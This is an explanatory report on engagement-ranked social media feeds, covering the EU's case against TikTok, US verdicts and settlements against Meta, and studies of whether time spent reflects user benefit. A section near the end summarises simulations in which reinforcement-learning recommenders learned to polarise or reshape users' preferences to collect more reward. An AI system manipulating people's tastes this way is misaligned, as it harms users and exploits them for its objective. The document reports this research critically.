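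Outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the November evidence is, because the Commission has not said how many accounts it used or how they behaved. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot adapt to them. Someone who receives 400 videos a day would see 20,000 in 50 days, so the sample could describe one long history or many short ones. If the investigators relied on automated accounts with a single interest, TikTok can object that the results exaggerate how much feeds narrow. The Commission could answer that objection by using the internal data to show how often real users' feeds narrow in the same way.

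The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want rather than on implicit signals such as viewing time. This would address the main weakness of viewing time, which is that it cannot distinguish interest from distress. TikTok would no longer show more diet videos to someone who lingered on one unless they asked for them.

Few people use ranking controls, so a feed built only on explicit signals would have little data on most users, and TikTok would have to ask them far more often. Explicit signals can also lead users into a rabbit hole. A search is more deliberate than a long look, and TikTok's staff believed that Nasca's searches had contributed to his feed. Some subjects would therefore still need a limit on repetition, whatever signals the ranking uses.

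TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", in a statement quoted in *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company has not released data on whether pressing "not interested" keeps a subject out of users' feeds, which would be the most direct reply to the Commission.

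### From a preliminary finding to a decision

None of these findings is final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, also has a part in the procedure, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission can then close the case, accept binding promises from TikTok or decide that the company broke the law. If it decides against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and TikTok could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

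Both of the other outcomes have precedents under the Act. In December 2025 TikTok settled the advertising transparency part of the investigation by making binding commitments, and the Commission fined X €120 million over transparency failures. Neither case required a company to change how it ranks its feed. Such a change would affect revenue much more than a new advertising archive would.

In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts November's finding as the fifth in the proceedings against TikTok and complains that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. It argues that the Commission could already intervene. Acting before a final decision would protect users sooner, but TikTok would have to redesign the feed for 170 million people before it could test the evidence. For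 now, the effect on other platforms is indirect. Officials said they were looking beyond TikTok and that the investigation had directly inspired a provision in the EU's proposed KIDS Act.

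## The American trials over young people's use of social media

The European Commission can find TikTok in breach of EU law without showing that its feed made anyone ill. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so families and state governments have relied on older laws against negligence, deception and public nuisance. Two juries found against platforms in March 2026. Companies settled most later test cases before a jury could decide them.

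### The March verdicts

The two juries decided different questions. The New Mexico jury returned its verdict on 24 March and the Los Angeles jury on 25 March, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

In the Los Angeles case, a young woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. She accused them of negligence for failing to take reasonable care in designing their apps and failing to warn users of the dangers. Under California law, she had to show that their negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, but not that it was the only cause. Meta blamed her difficulties on her home life. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

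The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July. Six million dollars is trivial for either of them, but the case mattered because it was a bellwether, a trial chosen to help the parties in many similar lawsuits judge what those claims are worth.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 after his office set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. Torrez said the account quickly filled with sexual content and approaches from predators. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

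Neither verdict measures how much harm feeds do. A company can mislead the public about a product that injures very few people, so the New Mexico verdict is mainly evidence about Meta's statements. The Los Angeles jury did consider whether the apps caused harm, but only to one person, so its finding doesn't show how many others they have hurt.

### Design claims and Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, so someone harmed by a video usually cannot sue the platform for showing it or for failing to take it down. The plaintiffs therefore sued over features the companies had built, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks. They argued that these features are dangerous whatever people post, and that a company could fix them without removing any posts.

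A federal appeals court had already accepted this theory in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents had sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The court let the case go ahead because the claim was about Snap's own filter, not anyone's message.

The theory is harder to apply to a recommender, because a recommender orders other people's posts, and choosing and arranging material is also much of what publishers do. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge handling the federal cases, ruled on the alleged defects individually. She allowed product-liability claims over poor parental controls, weak age checks and the lack of tools for users to limit their own use. She held that Section 230 blocked such claims over endless feeds, the lack of default time limits, and algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

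California's state courts were more receptive. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in the Los Angeles cases, allowed negligence claims because the plaintiffs alleged that the features worked regardless of what users were watching. Judges have therefore differed on how much of a ranking system counts as design, and the appeals could lead to a firmer answer.

### Internal research and goals for time spent

The states began investigating Meta after the Wall Street Journal published internal research in 2021. In *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls*, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman quoted a company slide reporting that 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that most girls with this problem said Instagram helped or made no difference, and that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls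 who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. All these figures rely on girls' own judgements of how Instagram affected them, and they could have overestimated or underestimated the harm.

Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a better test. In 2020 Meta had worked with the research firm Nielsen on a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project. The school districts suing the company accused it of burying evidence of harm, while its spokesman Andy Stone said the method was flawed. His objection has some force, because people who give up an app know they have done so and may expect to feel better, but it would also have been a reason to run a better study.

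The states' complaint against Meta quotes a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg listed a 12 per cent rise in time spent over three years among his goals. Testifying in Los Angeles in February 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta used to set such goals but had since changed its approach. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a jury in Oakland that August that Meta had consistently put profit before safety and concentrated on how often and how long people used its products. He also said that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety.

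These goals are strong evidence of what Meta wanted its feeds to achieve, but they do not show that the company intended to make anyone ill, since broadcasters and game makers also want people to stay longer. Zuckerberg's answer is only partly convincing, because Meta still tells its investors that extra time spent is a sign of better ranking.

### What the New Mexico court ordered

In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of evidence without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance. This legal claim traditionally covers conduct such as blocking roads or polluting rivers, but states have also used it against tobacco and opioid companies. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, and that young people in the state also used other platforms.

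On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ruled against Meta. He found that Meta had used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to keep people on its platforms, and that these features had contributed to depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders among young people. He compared the company to a polluting factory, because the effects on children spread to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

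Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the earlier $375 million penalty. Of this, $420 million will go to treatment, $90 million to screening, and the rest to prevention, referrals and oversight. The other requirements apply for five years and include monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on contact from adults, and safeguards for AI chatbots, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL, *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

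None of the listed measures changes how the feed is ranked, although Judge Biedscheid blamed recommendations for part of the harm. Torrez had asked for changes to the recommendation systems, but the judge declined to order them because of concerns about Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

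A much larger New Mexico judgment against Meta has little to do with these questions. In October another judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

### The settlements

The Oakland trial at which Béjar testified began on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use, concealing the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, while California's lawyer gave a figure of $193 billion. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have departed from its verdict (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Meta social media trial*).

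Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, but about $5 billion of that depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Even the full amount would average less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. If they last, the new limits on teenagers' use may cost Meta more than the payments.

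Three states did not join the deal. New Mexico had its own judgment, Texas made a separate agreement, and Florida's attorney general called the deal inadequate and planned to go to trial.

TikTok reached a similar agreement with Alabama in September, just before the first jury trial of a state's claims against the company was due to begin. The Associated Press's *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) reports that the state could receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states settle.

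| | New Mexico order (Meta) | Settlement with 47 states (Meta) | Alabama settlement (TikTok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $567 million, after a $375 million penalty | Up to $17.1 billion | At least $100 million |
| Limit on teenagers' use | Monthly | Two hours a day | Two hours a day |
| Night-time block | None reported | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Personalised feed | No change ordered | Teenagers can switch it off | Teenagers can switch it off |

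Meta's settlement imposes a daily limit and a night-time block that only a parent can lift. If its competitors agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers and accept an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The terms do not cover endless scrolling. Most last for ten years, but Meta has initially committed to the daily limit and the night-time block for only five, according to CyberInsider.

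The settlement hides like counts from teenagers automatically but leaves the personalised feed on unless they switch it off. That default will probably matter more than the right to change it, because Meta's own figures on hidden like counts showed that few people change a default. However, Meta must show teenagers prompts with a clear option to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, so more of them may do so than if the setting were buried in a menu. Those who keep the personalised feed will see it for fewer hours, but the settlement does not stop Meta from ranking it by predicted engagement.

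A second Los Angeles test case ended in settlements in the autumn. It combined the claims of Kadence, 18, from Mississippi, and Shawna, 16, from Illinois, who objected to features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. TikTok and YouTube settled first, Meta followed around the time of jury selection, and Snap settled on 2 November, the week opening statements were due. The terms are confidential. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the child safety campaigner Sarah Gardner, who believes Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. That is possible, but a company that expected to win might also settle to avoid an unpredictable jury.

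The agreement with the states does not settle claims by individuals or by the more than 1,300 school districts that have sued social media companies. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to "stop the bleeding" from such lawsuits would not work.

### Evidence on adolescent mental health

Researchers disagree about whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health in general. Much of the early dispute was about correlations. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 young people. Those who used more technology tended to have lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

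Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied that this average combined social media with television and girls with boys. When they analysed girls' social media use separately, they found correlations of around 0.2, which would explain about 4 per cent of the variation. This is a fair criticism of the first result. But neither analysis shows whether the social media use or the unhappiness came first, and unhappy girls may spend more time online.

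Following the same children for several years helps with that problem, but the results conflict. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, by a small 0.07 to 0.09 on a standardised scale. More symptoms did not predict more use later. Cheng and colleagues (2025), at the University of Manchester, followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression. Both studies relied on young people's own estimates of their social media use, which are often inaccurate.

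Some of the best evidence of cause and effect comes from Facebook's early history. The site opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, mostly for reasons unrelated to students' health. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the staggered dates to compare students who had just gained access with students who had not. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical student from the middle to a position worse than about 53 per cent of students.

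Experiments on children are rare. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 89 Danish families either to carry on as usual or to cut their leisure screen use to three hours a week per person for two weeks. Parents in the families that cut back reported fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties in their children, a moderate effect of 0.53 standard deviations. But the parents knew which group they were in, and the families cut back on films and games as well as social media. Ferguson (2024) reviewed 27 experiments, most of them with adults, and found that the average effect of social media on mental health was close to zero.

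The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, although social media could harm some of them. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) goes further and argues that the Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts rest on a premise experts have rejected. But the average effect can be small even if a minority is seriously harmed. An average of 0.085 standard deviations could mean a slight change in everyone, or a severe change of 1.7 standard deviations in one person in 20 and none in the rest. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether Kaley had been harmed.

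### Which part of the app does the harm

Hardly any of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking. The surveys measure hours of use, and an hour on Instagram includes the order of posts, their content, notifications, like counts and endless scrolling. Giving up screens for two weeks removes all of these at once.

The early Facebook study is the most informative on this point because the site did not yet rank content by engagement. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006 and the like button in 2009. In 2005, students looked up one another's profiles, and Braghieri and colleagues found signs that unfavourable comparison with other students caused much of the damage, so social comparison can do harm without a recommender. A recommender might make it worse by selecting the most enviable photographs posted by millions of strangers, but a study of Facebook in 2005 cannot test that.

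Researchers have isolated the effects of ranking more successfully in adults. People given a chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment used the site less, so ranking may do some of its harm by increasing use. But the published findings from that experiment and from the experiments on X are mainly about politics. For teenagers, the closest thing to a suitable test may be TikTok's unpublished comparison of users with and without its safeguard against repetitive videos.

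The settlements may not fill this gap. Meta must give an independent research foundation data from users who consent, but teenagers who switch off the personalised feed will probably differ from those who keep it. To measure each feature's effect separately, researchers would need to assign features at random, giving some teenagers a chronological feed that scrolls forever and others a ranked feed that stops.

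Judge Biedscheid could make Meta pay by finding that the features had jointly contributed to a public burden, without determining how much each one contributed. But without knowing each feature's contribution, nobody can say whether the order's time limits will remove most of the harm or very little.

### Product design or editorial choice

Some critics of the verdicts also dislike Meta. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls it "a terrible company" that has put growth before safety, but considers the legal theory dangerous. It argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, and so made Section 230 largely ineffective without its being repealed. Meta (2025) made a related argument in a lawsuit against a California law, describing the choice of posts for teenagers' feeds as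 a form of protected expression.

Design and content are difficult to separate, as the critics say. An endless, autoplaying feed would keep very few teenagers awake if the videos didn't interest them. If the harm depends on particular videos, a platform that fears lawsuits can reduce its risk by removing them, including lawful posts that help some people, such as accounts of recovering from an eating disorder. Large companies can pay for lawyers and age checks, but a small forum that can't might close its discussions to minors.

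The plaintiffs can reply that the same videos would do less damage if the app were easier to stop using. A notification at 2 a.m. wakes a child whatever it links to, and turning it off censors nobody. The main remedies so far support this reply, because time limits, muted notifications at night and hidden like counts apply to all posts equally. But time limits still restrict when teenagers can read and speak, and a two-hour limit applies to a political discussion as much as to dance videos.

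Other terms are closer to what the critics fear. Meta must use content controls against harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, and it must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. Removing a doubtful post may often be the quickest way to deal with a report, although neither term requires Meta to delete lawful posts.

Some observers also object that the states used a settlement to obtain what a law or court order could not constitutionally have imposed, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 ruling gives this objection some support, because she barred product-liability claims over missing time limits and night-time blocks. Haley Hinkle of the children's group Fairplay told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve these protections, Meta had admitted that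 design can be regulated. But a company can agree to terms that a court could not force on it, so Meta's request does not amount to that admission. Governments that want to change ranking itself without the company's consent still need legislation that can survive a constitutional challenge.

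## Experiments on whether engagement measures what users value

The plaintiffs in the American trials presented long hours on an app as a symptom of harm, while Meta tells its investors that extra time is a sign of better ranking. Either can be right, depending on the person and the time of day. To find out how often engagement reflects benefit, economists have measured things that a feed's click log omits, such as whether customers keep what they buy, how people feel after leaving a platform, and how much money they would accept to leave it.

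### The case for engagement

People go back to the restaurants and newspapers they like and drop the ones they don't. Their behaviour also involves a trade-off, because an hour spent on one film can't be spent on another, whereas a survey answer requires giving up very little and may be careless. When a service offers thousands of items, a good guess about what someone wants saves that person from searching.

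Shops are a good place to test this argument because customers spend money and can return products that disappoint them. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer. One group saw products ranked to suit their browsing history, and the other saw bestsellers first. The personalised group was 10 per cent less likely to return a purchase and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. If personalisation had merely led people to buy things they did not want, returns should have gone up.

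Donnelly and colleagues, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used another large randomised experiment at an online retailer to estimate consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what it costs. They inferred from the rankings that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit. Personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially compared with a list of bestsellers. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that some shoppers gained much more than others.

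Shoppers in that experiment searched more with personalised rankings. They may have found more products worth looking at, but a badly organised shop can also make people look at more products, so the length of a search is weak evidence of whether the rankings helped. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023) separates three ways in which recommendations could raise sales: they can lead people to products of higher value, make it easier to move between pages, or put more information on each page. In its field experiment, leading people to higher-value products mattered most, a result that favours personalisation.

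Korganbekova and Zuber estimated how much the data behind these gains is worth to shoppers. They retrained Wayfair's system as if browsers deleted each customer's history after seven days, then simulated how people would shop. Their estimate of consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18, and price-sensitive shoppers lost the most.

Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, found that personalised hotel rankings help travellers if prices stay the same, but leave them worse off once hotels adjust their prices. Hotels shown mainly to travellers they suit have less reason to keep prices low.

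### Better recommendations at Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay the same fee however much they watch, so their viewing does not directly show how much they value it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million American users. They estimated that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix ranked by popularity, and by 4 per cent if it went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

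They also asked why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51 per cent of the gap would exist without the recommendation, because the system picks people who already like that kind of title. Another 42 per cent came from those people responding more strongly to the recommendation than others would. Only 7 per cent was the effect that showing the title would have on any user. On this estimate, Netflix's recommender works mostly by matching titles to people, and very little through exposure alone.

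*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested newer improvements on 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the starting version of the recommender while the other received every update.

| Measure, per user | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
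| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |
| Share of plays with a thumbs-up | Slightly lower |

People found more titles that they liked, but the average title they played was no better, and by some measures slightly worse. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the updates led people to start extra titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these lowered the average. This benign explanation fits their finding that people tend to like titles less the more of them they play. Still, hours watched rose without any clear rise in satisfaction per title.

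Netflix employed or paid everyone who worked on the two studies, though the outside academics also held university posts, and the company has an obvious interest in the value of its recommender. Even so, Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say precisely how much users benefit. They treat engagement as a sign that customers will stay, and staying as a sign that customers are satisfied. This reasoning is stronger for a subscription than for a free feed, because subscribers who regret the time they spent watching can cancel and save money.

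### Two selves with one account

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how engagement could mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Whatever the reflective self wants, the video pulls the user on to the next one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The user leaves when the reflective self has had enough and the pull fails. A wanted video is worth v on average, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and each takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. This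 gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos the reflective self wants, and the second covers the extra videos watched after those. The table applies the formulas to three invented feeds, with v set to 5 and W to 1.

| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still wanting more (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
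| Chance of being pulled on (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wanted videos | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Extra videos | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Session length | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Net value to the user | 19 | 4 | 11 |

The user spends more than twice as long on feed C as on feed A but gets little more than half as much value from it. A platform that tested both and kept the one with longer sessions would keep C.

Feed A is worth almost five times as much to the user as feed B, but these two are even harder to tell apart. Their session lengths have the same distribution, not just the same average, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. An analyst with a log of a billion sessions could work out that one probability is 0.8 and the other 0.5, but not which is p and which is q.

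Return visits help only a little in measuring what users value. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and in this example it would open any of the three feeds, since each is worth more than staying away. If engineers kept raising p in feed C, sessions would grow until p reached about 0.95. At that point the extra videos would take away as much value as the wanted ones added, and beyond it the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. The platform would see engagement rise steadily, and then some of its heaviest users would delete their accounts.

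Videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that in a feed with q at 0.8, the value of a wanted video rises with the pull, p, so that v = 5 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from 5 videos to 6 and raises the net value from 20 to 21. Raising p again to 0.8 lengthens the session to 9 but lowers the net value to 19.2. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only over the first increase, and a platform cannot tell from session lengths alone where value starts to fall. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms need another kind of information, and that even a small amount would help.

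The model treats the reflective self's judgement as the person's true interest, which is debatable. Someone may enjoy an hour of silly videos and regret it only because they feel they should have been reading. The model also gives no estimate of p for any real service. The conflict it describes appears in surveys. For example, X's users rated the political posts in their ranked feed below those in the chronological one. But measuring the size of the conflict takes an experiment.

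### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater well-being, though they should have been worse off if time on a platform measures its benefit. They also knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised.

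After the experiment, participants who had stayed off Facebook used it much less than the others and put a lower value on having it. They apparently wanted it less after living without it than their earlier use had suggested. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual estimates of what Facebook is worth to people may be too high.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, part of the 2020 election project with Meta. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Because both groups gave up the app for a while, the comparison is less affected by the fact that people who quit may expect to feel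 better.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | No significant change |

The emotional state index combined three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Averaged over both platforms, the change was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy have an average effect of about 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they tested.

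Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group on that platform. This matches the concerns about young women in the lawsuits, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram with the TikTok videos, YouTube clips and web pages that replaced them, and found the two platforms slightly worse for people's mood. An experiment in which people slept instead might find a larger effect. In 2018, people reported moving more of their time offline, but the researchers had no records of phone use to check this.

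Both experiments also relied on self-reported well-being from people who knew why they were being paid. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited in 2020 finished the study. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, which probably removed many of the people who value the platforms most. The 2020 estimate covers only five additional weeks, just before an election. The estimated effects were larger for more politically active people, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the effects depended on the campaign.

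Happiness is also only part of what people want, and a user might accept a slightly worse mood in return for news or photographs of a grandchild. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that users benefit in proportion to the time they spend on a platform, because cutting out 37 minutes of Facebook or 20 minutes of Instagram a day made people, if anything, marginally happier. The results do not show that ranking was responsible, since deactivation removes access to friends and messages as well as the algorithm.

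### Use that people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), comes closest to measuring how much use is impulsive. In 2020, the researchers installed a tracking app on the phones of about 2,000 Americans and focused on their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants received a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day. A person with perfect self-control would not need such a tool. Participants who had it cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits. Other participants were paid for three weeks to use the apps less. They continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

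The researchers then fitted an economic model to these responses and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The experiment measured the 16 per cent reduction directly, but the 31 per cent estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people form habits and how well they foresee their own temptation. The participants were also volunteers who agreed to have their phones monitored, and the experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic.

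Taken at face value, the estimate implies that people with full self-control would still choose more than two thirds of their current use. It does not support treating all use as beneficial or all of it as addiction. Because the estimate is an average, it also does not identify which minutes are unwanted, and a ranking system would need that information to stop encouraging them.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

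All of these experiments took individuals off platforms that their friends kept using. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students about leaving a platform alone and about leaving it together with other students at their college. The survey was designed so that their answers could have real consequences. The amounts below are averages for four weeks without the platform.

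| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone at their college to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The first row shows that students value both platforms highly by the usual measure. The second shows that, on average, they would prefer that nobody at their college used them. Both can be true if much of the $59 is compensation for being left out while everyone else is on TikTok. The researchers call this a collective trap, in which each student has a good reason to stay as long as the others do.

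No change in one person's behaviour would reveal such a trap. A student who opens TikTok every day to avoid missing out produces the same log as one who loves it. The reflective self in Kleinberg's model would also choose to open the app, so the student may have no self-control problem.

These figures are less reliable than those from deactivation, because the researchers did not observe what happened when a whole college left. Students may misjudge how they would feel after four weeks away, as the Facebook users of 2018 seem to have done, and some may have liked the idea of a collective break without wanting a permanent one. College students are also unusually likely to share a social circle. A retired person who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group would probably lose less by being the only one to leave, and gain less if everybody left.

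### Whether a recommender could learn to change its users

The discussion so far has treated users' tastes as fixed but hard to measure. Some computer scientists worry that a system rewarded for engagement over months could raise its score by changing those tastes.

Suppose a user reacts to half of the posts in a varied feed, or 50 out of every 100. The user at first reacts to only 30 per cent of strident political posts, but after seeing 20 of them becomes a committed partisan who reacts to 70 per cent. Showing only political posts then brings 6 reactions from the first 20 and 56 from the next 80, or 62 in total. A system optimised for reactions to the next post would avoid political posts, but one optimised for reactions to all 100 would learn to show them, without anyone at the company intending it and without any representation of what a partisan is.

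Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that used reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over time. It consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because this made their later responses easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found similar behaviour. As a remedy, they proposed that designers predict how a new recommender would change people and penalise it for moving them outside a range considered safe, which could be based on how they would have changed anyway.

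These simulations show that a learning system will find such a strategy if one exists, but the researchers wrote the rule by which exposure changes taste, so the simulations cannot show that one exists among real users. The remedy also requires a definition of an acceptable change in preferences, since a listener who comes to love jazz through recommendations may be grateful. It is also unclear how someone's tastes would have developed without a recommender, because every other source of music or news influences them too.

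Most platforms may not yet have systems capable of the strategy. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendations as largely experimental and not widely deployed. Kuaishou's OneRec is a large exception, but its published rewards are based on how a user responds to one list of videos, so they would do little to reinforce a change in taste whose benefit came a month later. The risk should grow as companies adopt long-term targets, often because short-term clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction.

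Studies of deployed recommenders show that they can influence users, but not that any system learned to seek that influence. Turning on X's ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists and changed some of their opinions, so a recommender can alter what its users later choose to see. But a system that predicted only the next reaction could have had the same effect by accident. The experiments with slanted YouTube recommendations found little change in opinion, though they were brief. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the researchers could not tell whether the platform had found people's existing tastes or helped to create new ones.

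A direct test would randomly assign people to two recommenders, one trained on immediate responses and the other on engagement over several months. Researchers would then measure both groups' tastes using material that neither system had chosen. Netflix has kept millions of people on different versions for 60 days, which is long enough to begin such a test, but its published results cover only what people watched and rated on Netflix.

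## Feeds ranked for something other than engagement

In Kleinberg's model, a platform cannot tell from behaviour alone when more viewing stops being good for the viewer, so it needs another source of information. Researchers and companies have tried five main ones. Engineers can use each to score posts, then use that score in place of predicted engagement or, more often, add it to predicted engagement.

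| Aim | How a post gets its score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Estimated chance that this user would rate the post well | A sample of answers, and records of everyone's behaviour |
| Chosen topics | Match between the post and what the user has asked for | Users' choices, and a topic label for each post |
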